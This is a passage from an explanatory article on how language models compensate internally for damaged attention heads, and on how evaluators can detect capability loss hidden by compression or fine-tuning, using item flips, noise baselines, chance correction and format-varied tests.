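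The other mechanism they found is in the neurons, the small units that make up a feed-forward block. Some neurons partly erase what an earlier head has added. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron then subtracts 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose layers each have 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's lost contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

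Rushing and Nanda also suggest that backups might exist because each layer refines the running sum, as if it were a draft answer. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would normally leave nothing for the others. Consistent with this, the "backup" name movers copy names in some ordinary text even when the model is undamaged. But some basic types of head seem to have no backups, so the idea can explain only part of what a network does.

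### Separating the damage from the harm

Gupta and colleagues applied this work to compression. They wanted to know how much of the damage self-repair hides, and whether the amount depends on the size of the model. They used the same kind of sentence as Wang and colleagues and damaged the retrieval heads, meaning the heads that find the right name and raise its logit. They then measured five quantities, all in logits and averaged over prompts:

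- D, the deficit, is how much the damaged heads' contribution to the lead has fallen.
- R, the release of suppression, is how much less the suppressing heads take off the lead than they did before.
- B, the backup response, is the net change in the contributions of all the other heads and feed-forward blocks.
- N, the normalization term, is the remaining change, which comes from the final rescaling.
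- H, the output harm, is how far the lead actually falls.

They are related by

H = D − R − B − N

This is an identity, so it holds whatever the network does. The lead is the sum of every component's contribution plus a remainder due to rescaling. Each component is damaged, suppressing or neither, so the changes in the three groups' contributions and in the remainder must add up to the change in the lead. R, B and N are usually positive and reduce the harm, but any of them can be negative and add to it.

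In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that Wang and colleagues studied, switching off the ten strongest retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The suppressing heads had reduced the lead by 0.41 in the intact model, so they had already released most of what they could. When Gupta and colleagues removed more heads, backup supplied most of the repair. Eventually the removed heads' contribution exceeded the entire original lead, so without repair the model would on average have favored the wrong name, but it still favored the right one.

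Quantized heads keep working, so for them D is the measured fall in their contribution. The ten crudely quantized heads mentioned earlier were in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. Their contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up 1.16 logits, or 68% of the loss. The intact model's lead averaged 4.31 logits. The heads' loss equaled 39% of that lead, but the lead shrank by only about 13%, which would change few answers on a test that only records which name scores higher.

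Gupta and colleagues deliberately made this quantization bad by spreading its sixteen levels over a much wider range than the weights needed. The 1.70 therefore shows what repair can hide and does not estimate the damage from a good quantizer. When they chose the levels sensibly, two of the six Pythia models they tested never reached a deficit of 0.5 logits, even though they quantized 170 heads in one of those two.

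### Why the larger models repaired less

The Pythia models are useful for comparing sizes because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Switching off ten heads damages some of them more than others, so Gupta and colleagues estimated how much each model would repair if the deficit were 0.5 logits. The 410M model would repair about 0.55, making its lead 0.05 higher than before the damage. The 12B model, with 12 billion weights, would repair only about 0.12, leaving a deficit of 0.38.

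They then repeated the comparison with deficits of about 0.8 logits. They chose the damage using one set of prompts before measuring its effects on 2,000 new ones. The table gives the results in logits, with the attention and feed-forward parts of the backup response added together.

| Model | Deficit D | Release R | Backup B | Normalization N | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
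| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the damage, while 54 to 68% of it remained in the three larger ones. Most of the change occurs between 1.4B and 2.8B, so compensation appears to drop sharply there rather than decline steadily with size. With only one model of each size, chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern.

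Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the amount of suppression available to release. In the intact 410M model, the suppressing heads reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits, or a quarter. In the 12B model, they reduced it by only 0.2 logits, or about 5%. When the researchers measured the lead after each layer, it rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller models, but was highest at the end in the two largest. They hypothesize that this difference arises because small models overshoot and need suppression to correct the excess, while large models form the answer more precisely.

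The evidence for this is suggestive. In earlier versions of four of the models, saved during training, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together, but the researchers didn't manipulate either one to see whether the other would change. The overshoot also disappeared when they measured it by comparing the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only why the release of suppression fell, and the backup response fell too. To find out whether large models lack backups, Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads again and held the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model. In the 12B model this raised the harm from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, so the backups had been preventing 0.30 logits of harm. But the net contribution of the undamaged attention heads, excluding the suppressing ones, rose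 by only 0.07. Some of the changes in the 34 responding heads may have canceled each other out, but the researchers haven't tested this.

In the 1B model, the two kinds of repair depend closely on each other. One head supplied nearly all of the model's backup response from attention. Holding that head fixed raised harm by only 0.10 logits, but also holding the suppressing heads fixed brought harm to 0.82, slightly more than the deficit. Apparently, the suppressing heads can make up for missing backup. Their release was near zero in the ordinary run, probably because the backup had restored the name and given them something to suppress again. The identity divides up only the repair that took place, so a small R or B doesn't mean that this kind of repair was unavailable.

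The trend also appeared when Gupta and colleagues quantized the retrieval heads with sensibly chosen levels. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, an older family of open models, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest.

Pruning gave a less clear result. The researchers removed half the attention heads but always spared the suppressing ones. When they chose to remove many of the strongest retrieval heads, the network repaired some of the damage at every size, though less in larger models. When they chose heads at random, repair stayed around zero with no steady trend. Pruning half the heads can also remove the ones that would have made up for the loss, so self-repair may hide less of the damage from pruning than the experiments on targeted damage suggest.

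These results all come from one retrieval task with sentences built from templates. The size comparisons use models from 2022 and 2023, the largest with 12 billion weights. The quantization was simulated and did not alter the suppressing heads. If a real compression method damaged those heads too, the balance could change in either direction.

### Whether the repair comes from the ablation

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but they came to doubt this because of the rescaling effect. An ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and some "repair" may be a side effect of that. They singled out zero ablation, which sets a part's output to zero, because it changes the size of the running sum the most.

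*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this doubt to ablation in general, since any ablation replaces a part's output with some other value, and the result depends on which value. The paper puts these values on a scale where +1 means the part carries its normal signal, 0 means it favors neither answer, and −1 means it carries the signal for the opposite answer. Researchers who ablate a part usually don't choose a point on this scale. When the paper's researchers replaced the output of one name mover in GPT-2 small with its average, the typical value was close to 0, but for 40% of the sentence pairs the value fell outside the range from −1 to +1. If the replacement output comes from a random prompt, its value can be near +1 or −1.

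If repair switches on only after damage, a repairing part should do nothing new until the signal falls to some threshold. To look for such a threshold, the researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers turned those neurons' signal down in steps and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. The results were close to a straight line,

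contribution = own part + slope × signal

where the own part is what the unit contributes when the signal is at 0. For 68 of the units the slope was clearly different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. The paper calls these 52 counterweights, because the stronger the main signal, the more they pull against it. In one neuron of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the own part averages about −0.22 and the slope is −0.73. It contributes −0.95 when the signal is normal and −0.22 when the signal is gone. Someone who compared only those two points would record 0.73 logits of repair, although the neuron had followed the same rule throughout.

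The fitted straight lines also predicted new measurements at intermediate signal strengths, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range, but a slightly curved line predicted them better. The experiment therefore supports a smooth response over a sudden switch, with weaker support for an exactly straight line. The researchers picked units whose weights link them to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical of networks in general.

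Much of the earlier evidence fits this account. R in the identity is, by definition, a release of suppression that existed before the damage, and the neurons that stop erasing are another example of such a release. The paper also tested ten later heads from the circuit for names in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was the head that McDougall and colleagues had studied, with a slope seven times the next largest. The account could also explain why Rushing and Nanda found repair so erratic, since a random replacement gives a different dose each time. Nobody has checked this on their data.

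The paper attributes at most 4.5% of the audited responses to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because deleting a head's output tends to shrink the running sum, while swapping in the output for the opposite answer need not shrink it.

The backup response is harder to explain in this way. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, switched off the three name movers in GPT-2 small again. The lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their earlier output, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Switching off both groups together did 1.9 times the total damage of switching off each one separately. The effect also remained when they kept the rescaling fixed. So the extra output from the backup heads does support the answer.

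This doesn't settle whether backup heads switch on or respond in proportion, because a contribution that rises as the main signal falls also has a negative slope. But these heads were already helping in the intact model and then helped more, so calling this the release of a counterweight is a stretch. Another difference is that the backup heads hardly responded when Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from them but left it in place for the rest of the network. The backup heads seem to respond to something broader than the missing signal itself.

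*Every Ablation Is a Dose* accepts that some parts might do nothing in an intact model and activate only after damage. Gong and colleagues prove that testing parts one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish these parts from irrelevant ones. Researchers have to damage the network first to find them.

The dispute is about why the output holds up. Whichever explanation is right, an evaluator still sees the output fall by less than the damaged heads' contribution. Ablation can also match a real modification. When a developer prunes a head, its output becomes zero, just as it does in zero ablation. In the quantization experiments, the heads kept running with damaged weights.

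The counterweight account implies a limit on this kind of repair, because a network can't release much more suppression than it had to begin with. In the 410M model, the suppression was almost used up after Gupta and colleagues switched off ten heads. If a developer prunes a model and then quantizes it, the quantizing may therefore do more visible harm than it would have done alone.

### What a small drop in score means

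A test score can understate the damage inside a model for two reasons. Self-repair reduces the loss before it reaches the output, and the lead can then shrink a good deal before any answer changes. In the table, the 410M model's retrieval heads lost 0.80 logits, but its lead went up slightly. An accuracy test would find no loss in that model. A small drop in score is therefore weak evidence that a modification did little damage.

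The damage may still not matter to users if the repair works wherever they need the capability. But none of these experiments tested repaired models on harder versions of the task, where they might do worse. Wang and colleagues found that one extra mention of the right name, in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", cut the intact GPT-2 small's average lead from 3.55 to 1.23 logits. The wrong name then came out ahead 23% of the time. If damage had already reduced the lead on easy sentences by half a logit, the model would have a smaller margin on these harder ones, even if its accuracy on the easy ones hadn't changed.

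Developers also can't assume that a compression method safe for a small model will be safe for a larger one. In the experiments with deficits of about 0.8 logits, the damage would have looked harmless at 1.4B but took more than half a logit off the lead at 12B. Larger models won't always lose more, since the same method may do less damage to their heads. Trying a method on a small model first costs less, but the evaluator still has to test the size that people will use.

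An evaluator with access to the weights can compare the original and modified models' leads as well as their answers. Measuring the deficit is much harder because it requires knowing which heads do the task, and researchers have identified those heads for only a few simple tasks.

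## Comparing the two models item by item

The first check needs only the models' answers. The evaluator runs the original and modified models on the same test items under the same settings and keeps every answer. Item flips are the answers that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Suppose the original model gets 820 of 1,000 items right and the modified model gets 815. A drop of half a point looks harmless, but the item-by-item record might be:

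| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 750 | 70 |
| Original model wrong | 65 | 115 |

The modified model has lost 70 items and gained 65, which takes its total from 820 to 815. If the 70 lost items are scattered across the test, they may be little more than noise. But if 40 of them come from the 50 Swahili items that the original model got right, the modified model has lost most of its Swahili, and gains elsewhere have hidden the loss.

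### How often answers flip

Researchers noticed the problem before large language models were common. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, credit Hooker and colleagues with showing that compressed networks can match the original network's overall accuracy but still differ from it on a narrow subset of examples.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for compressed language models. It compared quantized versions of the older Llama 2 and Yi chat models with the 16-bit originals. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit method flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU, a broad four-option test of academic knowledge, and 3 to 6% on an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. When the researchers removed layers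 from the end of a model, flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed, even while accuracy barely changed.

On a four-option test, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only about a third of changes to a wrong answer make it right. Gains can still nearly match losses, partly because wrong answers change more often. Dutta and colleagues found that models are less sure of their wrong answers. In Llama 2 70B, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

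The right answers a model gains don't always make up for the ones it loses. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two 4-bit versions of a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 questions, one version lost 436 right answers and gained 430, so its accuracy hardly changed. The other lost 762 and gained 560, and its accuracy fell by 0.65 points.

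A high flip rate shows that a model behaves differently, but not that it has got worse. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. Felicio measured how far each copy's next-token probabilities had moved, using a quantity called total variation:

total variation = ½ × the sum, over all tokens, of |original probability − modified probability|

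The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation (median ratio 1.05). The number of changed tokens therefore mostly reflects how far the probabilities moved, regardless of direction. Khan and Tiwari found a similar relation in a much smaller model when they rounded its weights, but not when they deleted layers.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds steady. They had GPT-4 grade the compressed models' answers in two-turn conversations, and the versions with more flips tended to get lower grades. Multiple-choice accuracy did not show this difference in quality.

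### Running the original against itself

Some answers change even when nobody has modified the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests the computer is processing. This small difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything it writes after that may change too.

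To measure this noise, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with the same command on 25,282 items. They then compared the original with several altered versions:

| Version | Change in accuracy (points) | Items flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Original, on different hardware | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
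| 8-bit weights and intermediate results | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Original weights, 8-bit attention and stored context | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions have almost the same flip rate, but only one got measurably worse. Kübler and colleagues therefore object to judging a model by its flip rate alone, and test whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If the model has not got worse overall, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of seeing at least the observed number of losses among all the flips.

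In the invented example, 70 of the 135 flips are losses. A fair coin would land heads at least 70 times in 135 tosses about 37% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the model got worse overall. If 90 of the flips had been losses, the corresponding chance would be less than one in 10,000.

However, a model that has lost ability in Swahili and gained elsewhere can pass this test, so the evaluator should also run it within each language, subject and type of task. Kübler and colleagues include a version that tests for a drop on the worst benchmark and corrects for choosing the worst one. For one model with 8-bit weights, the test on all items gave a p-value of 0.21, while the test on the worst benchmark gave 0.014. An evaluator who notices a suspicious group only after seeing the results should confirm the drop on new items, because with enough groups one will look bad by chance.

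The modified model needs a repeat run too. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the same 4-bit model three times with identical settings and gave it 2,400 questions each time. Two of the runs differed from each other on 4 answers, and each differed from the third on 22. Quantizing the model to 4 bits had changed 136 answers, so noise can't explain the whole effect, but a single repeat could have understated the noise more than fivefold. For one 8-bit version, quantization changed 25 answers, barely more than the largest noise they measured. Noise also varied between models and between the programs used to run them, one of which gave identical answers after every restart.

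Both models should run on the same software, because the noise from a software change can't simply be subtracted afterward. When Blagojevich and Sunderland quantized a smaller model to 8 bits, 51 answers changed. When they also switched to a different program, only 47 changed, because some of the changes canceled out.

A software fault can look like a large loss of capability. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. A spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop, and the researchers suspect a bug in the program they used first.

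### Correcting for guesses

An evaluator who wants to know how much of a capability is left can divide the new score by the old one, but on a multiple-choice test this gives the model credit for guessing. Chance-corrected retention removes the guessing level first:

chance-corrected retention = (score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Chance is 0.25 on a four-option test and roughly zero on a math problem where the model has to produce the number. A result of 1 means the model has kept everything, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. The model in the earlier example, which falls from 30% to 25%, has a raw retention of 0.83 and a corrected retention of 0.

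In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) used both measures on four small models from which they had removed whole layers, choosing those that changed the running sum least. The table shows the share of the original score that each pruned model kept. Math, instruction following and function calling (choosing the right software function and filling in its arguments) have no meaningful guessing level.

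| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Math | Instruction following | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Pruning lowered the Llama model's score from 32% to just under 25%, about what guessing would score. Dividing the two scores makes the model seem to have kept three quarters of its knowledge. Dhoka and colleagues call this result fragile because the original was only 7 points above chance. With so little room for the score to fall, the test is a poor measure of how much knowledge the pruning destroyed. To measure loss, an evaluator should use a test on which the original does well.

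The collapse in function calling and math is much clearer, since it occurred in all four models and needed no correction. However, the function-calling scores mix two kinds of failure, because a model that can't write a valid call scores zero even if it can still choose the right function. Only 6% of the pruned Llama model's function calls were in a form a computer could read, and none of Qwen's were.

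Guessing can also distort comparisons between capabilities. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a study of pruned, quantized and distilled models, concluded that compression spares factual knowledge more than reasoning, but it did not correct for guessing. One pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.4% to 27.6% on MMLU, keeping 45% of its raw score. It kept only 6% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems without answer options. After correction, it kept 7% of its MMLU score, almost the same as on GSM8K. A more mildly pruned version still shows a gap, keeping 43% of its MMLU score after correction and 25% of its GSM8K score. The study's conclusion may well be right, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference.

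### What repair training brought back

Dhoka and colleagues then gave each pruned model a million tokens of repair training, split equally among six kinds of examples. The original models wrote the training answers, and where an answer could be checked, the researchers kept it only if it passed.

Function calling recovered to between 0.88 and 0.97 of its original score in three of the models, and to 0.54 in Qwen. Math recovered much less, to 0.38 in Llama and between 0.15 and 0.21 in the others. Longer training, on 4.48 million tokens, raised math to 0.58 in Llama and between 0.29 and 0.37 in the others, but it also lowered SmolLM2's function calling from 0.93 to 0.77. An evaluator therefore has to retest every capability after repair, including those that had already recovered.

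The researchers caution that their training data closely matched their benchmarks. For instance, they trained on math examples from the training portion of GSM8K and measured math scores on its test portion. The results therefore show recovery on these tests and may overstate recovery on other tasks that need the same capability. Llama's score for producing structured output rose to 1.49 times the original, so recovery alone can't explain it. The model had probably learned a format that the original handled badly.

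An average safety score can hide a serious change after repair training. The researchers averaged two rates, how often a model refused unsafe requests and how often it complied with harmless ones. The original Qwen model refused 97% of the unsafe requests and complied with 49% of the harmless ones, for an average of about 0.73. After one form of repair training without safety examples, it refused only 50% of the unsafe requests but complied with 94% of the harmless ones. The average was almost unchanged at 0.72 because the increase in compliance offset the drop in refusals.

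### Measuring forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often improves some capabilities while damaging others, so an average score can hide even more than it does after compression. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts losses and gains separately and adjusts both for guessing.

Suppose that the invented test has four options, and that a model which doesn't know an answer picks one at random. For every lucky guess there should be three unlucky ones. The original model got 18% of the items wrong, so it probably guessed another 6% correctly and knew the remaining 76%. To estimate how many losses are only lucky guesses that later failed, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses by the modified model's error rate. With k answer options,

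losses expected by chance = original error rate / (k − 1) × modified error rate

This gives 0.06 × 0.185, or about 1.1%. The raw losses were 7%, so chance-adjusted forgetting is 5.9%, or about 8% of what the original model could answer without guessing. The same 1.1% is subtracted from the gains, because some of them are lucky guesses too.

The adjustment is rough because it assumes that the modified model gets the original's lucky guesses wrong at its average error rate, 18.5%. If the modified model still doesn't know those answers and guesses again at random, it will get 75% of them wrong, and chance would account for 4.5 points of loss instead of 1.1. But it may repeat most of the original's guesses, and then chance would account for almost none of the loss. In this example, the true loss could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 7%.

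Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after further training, on about 100 sets of questions. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20% and high above 20%. Most of the training they studied caused low to moderate forgetting, less than they had expected from earlier research on repeated training. Training a base model to follow instructions or reason step by step brought large gains in math, while knowledge of facts and cultures suffered most. Larger models usually forgot less. A small amount of reasoning training had little effect on models that already followed instructions. The effects of large amounts varied widely, and no single factor explained them.

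Some of this apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the expected format. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model to find such answers, but they acknowledge that their measure can still count knowledge as forgotten when the model has it but no longer shows it. Evaluators should therefore keep the full text of each answer as well as its mark, and read some of the newly wrong answers before attributing them to forgotten knowledge.

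### Losses outside knowledge tests

An item-by-item comparison covers only the capabilities that its items require. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) assembled items from 28 benchmarks to cover what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data. After legal training, one 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tasks in other languages, a loss that the two standard tests alone would not have shown.

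The damage depended on the kind of training and on the model family. Training on example answers did the most harm. After legal training of this kind, knowledge and skills fell by an average of 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, while Qwen models stayed stable. Performance across languages fell by as much as 29.4% in Llama models. Consistency over several turns of conversation fell by 16.6% in Llama models and 10.2% in Gemma models. Training on pairs of better and worse answers did less damage, and it sometimes reversed part of the loss when it followed training on example answers. For example, instruction following in Llama models had fallen by 13.5% and recovered to 1.7% below the original.

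The largest changes were in default behavior. Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt requests that lacked some information, and their answers became much shorter. Thede and colleagues count these changes as forgetting, though they acknowledge that some may be acceptable trade-offs. This definition is too broad for an evaluator looking for masked loss, because a lawyer may prefer shorter answers, and a model that declines an incomplete request may still be able to handle it when told to try. To find out whether a capability is gone, the evaluator has to ask the model directly for a longer answer or an attempt.

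The researchers also fine-tuned on general data instead of legal data. This reduced some losses and increased others, so the comparison is still worth making when the training set is broad.

### Safety scores from models that have stopped making sense

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to write a coherent answer, which is taken for granted in a safety test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless data such as school science questions, then gave the models 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a model from Meta, classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

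The science questions called for single-letter answers. After this training, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights got 87% of them right, up from 78%. But Llama Guard flagged 49% of its replies to unsafe requests, up from 27%. For a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, the flagged share rose from 7% to 36%. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that harmless training had made both models dangerous.

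When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read replies from models like these, they found that many were incoherent, often just a single letter. Llama Guard had labeled many of these incoherent replies unsafe although they contained nothing harmful. The researchers conclude that these labels reflected a loss of capability rather than a loss of safety.

Counting those replies as safe would avoid the false alarm, but a harmless stray letter doesn't show that the model would refuse a dangerous request if it could still write a full answer. The researchers recommend measuring the replies' coherence as well as their safety. They measure coherence with perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. They also suggest rewriting unsafe requests in the format that the fine-tuned model now uses, such as multiple choice.

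Even when a model's replies are coherent, one safety test is not enough. Llama-8B fine-tuned on math problems looked safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. An evaluator who saw only the total scores could have reported either result.

### Choosing the items

Familiar items can make a modified model look better than it is. Khan and Tiwari compressed a model with 421 million weights that chooses among named options, and counted how often its answers changed. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of answers on items like those in its training and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Deleting six layers changed 0.9% and 9.1% of answers, respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original model was close to guessing on the public questions, and guesses change easily. Rare or unfamiliar items are most useful when the original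 model can answer them reliably.

Languages with little training text need their own scores, as the Swahili result from Wen and colleagues showed. Even a multilingual average can hide a loss like that if most of its languages are well supported. The evaluator should also test languages that users speak but the developers left out of the repair training or the sample text that guided pruning.

Tool use should be tested separately because some of the pruned models failed at it completely while still following many instructions. In *CapTrack*, tool use was mostly stable after fine-tuning, and the losses came mainly from tasks that required several calls in a row, so a test with one simple call per item could miss them. Recording whether each failed call had the wrong function, the wrong arguments or an invalid format also helps, since these faults need different repairs.

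Testing one capability doesn't show how much the others were damaged, because the capability that degrades most depends on the model family. The amount of damage also varies. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, it differed about a hundredfold between models compressed at the same setting.

Each group also needs enough items to produce a useful number of flips. If a group has four flips and all are losses, a fair coin would give the same result one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Five losses out of five would meet the threshold, as would nine out of ten, but eight out of ten would narrowly miss it. If about 5% of answers flip, a group of 100 items will produce only about five flips, so the test could detect damage only if every flip were a loss. A few hundred items per language or type of task is a more realistic minimum when the expected damage is small.

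To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions with some randomness in its answers, and 5,604 of them got the same mark every time. Leaving these out kept 86% of the flips in a 4-bit version and 89% in one of the 8-bit versions.

This is efficient for measuring whether a model got worse overall, but risky when looking for masked loss. The dropped questions include those the original model always answered correctly, and a loss there is less likely to be a chance switch between two answers the model rated almost equally. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that such losses can be rare. Their 27-billion-weight original was at least 90% confident on 19,233 questions, and one 4-bit version changed its answer on only 28 of them. The evaluator should keep a good sample of these questions and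 read every one that the modified model gets wrong. If several involve the same subject or skill, that is a reason to write more items about it and run both models again.

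## Taking away the help that the test format gives

An item-by-item comparison can miss a loss when the test format gives away part of the answer, because a damaged model can then match the original on item after item. The second check is therefore to ask both models the same questions several times, with less help each time. If the modified model falls further behind as the help is removed, the easier format was hiding a loss.

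### Three ways to ask one question

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, uses as its example a school science question about whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. An evaluator can ask this in three ways.

With scored options, the model writes nothing. The evaluator places each answer after the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives its tokens:

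score of an answer = ln p(first token) + ln p(second token, given the first) + …

Some multiple-choice tests score each answer by summing the log-probabilities the model gives its tokens, and count the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers the sum, so evaluators often divide it by the answer's length. If the correct answer is "iron", the model only has to give it a higher score than the three alternatives, even if it would have written something else.

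When the prompt lists the four possible answers, the model still has to write a response, but it can copy one of them or give its letter. In the free-answer format, it sees only the question.

Even an undamaged model scores differently in different formats. In published results collected by Gu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B got 60.2% on a science test when each answer option was scored without listing the options in the prompt, and 78.6% when the prompt listed them. Evaluators should therefore measure how far the modified model's score falls below the original's within each format, and then compare those drops.

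A list of options can also reveal the answer to a model that never sees the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing would score 10%. Other models may not use these cues, but if they did, correcting for chance would not remove the benefit, because it subtracts only the score expected from blind guessing.

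### Answers a pruned model could pick but not produce

Wen and colleagues ran this check on Qwen3-8B in nine languages. They removed half its weights with WANDA, which scores each weight by its size times the strength of its usual input and drops the lowest-scoring ones. They then asked the same 200 questions per language in all three formats. Each prompt included a passage to answer from, so the model did not need to recall the fact.

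The table shows the average drop in accuracy after pruning as a share of the accuracy the model could have lost in that format. This adjusts for the different starting scores.

| Format | What the evaluator supplies | What the model must do | Normalized drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored options | Each complete answer in turn | Give the right one the highest score | 0.05 |
| Options shown | The right answer among three wrong ones | Write the right one | 0.10 |
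| Free answer | No answers | Write the answer unaided | 0.21 |

The researchers tracked individual answers, using only the questions that the original model got right both with scored options and as free answers. After pruning, the model could still pick the right answer but no longer produce it for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. It got few questions wrong in both formats.

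The English figure is a useful rough baseline. Free-answer accuracy in English hardly fell, so gains on other questions probably offset most of that 12%. The Swahili figure is three times as high, and accuracy in Swahili fell sharply.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a list helps merely by showing what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Accuracy rose to 75.8% only when the list included the right answer. It was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with a list of three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. To test whether the wrong options were too easy to reject, the researchers replaced them with answers spelled as much like the right one as possible. The share of answers that the model could pick but not produce hardly changed, at 26.5% compared with 27.2%. Guiding the pruning with text in all the languages instead of only English raised accuracy in both formats, but left the gap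 between them at almost 44 points.

All these tests left the model one cue, because the wrong options were answers to other questions and would seldom have appeared in the passage. A model could often have found the right option by matching it to the passage, without understanding the question, so the scored options are weaker evidence that it still had that understanding. The warning to evaluators still holds, since a model that passes by matching has even less of the capability than its score suggests.

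### Whether the answer was demoted or erased

When the pruned model could pick an answer but not produce it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 among the model's 151,936 possible tokens. If pruning had erased these answers, their first tokens should have ranked far lower. The median rank was 17 for questions that the original model had already failed. When the pruned model answered "the 15th century" to the question about the Azores, the first token of the exact answer still ranked third.

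The researchers also had each model answer 100 questions per language ten times, with some randomness, and counted a question as recoverable if any of the ten answers was right. The share of recoverable questions barely changed, from 57.0% before pruning to 56.3% after. But when the models gave only their top choice at each step, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Pruning seems to have left many right answers ranked just below the models' top choice, rather than removing them.

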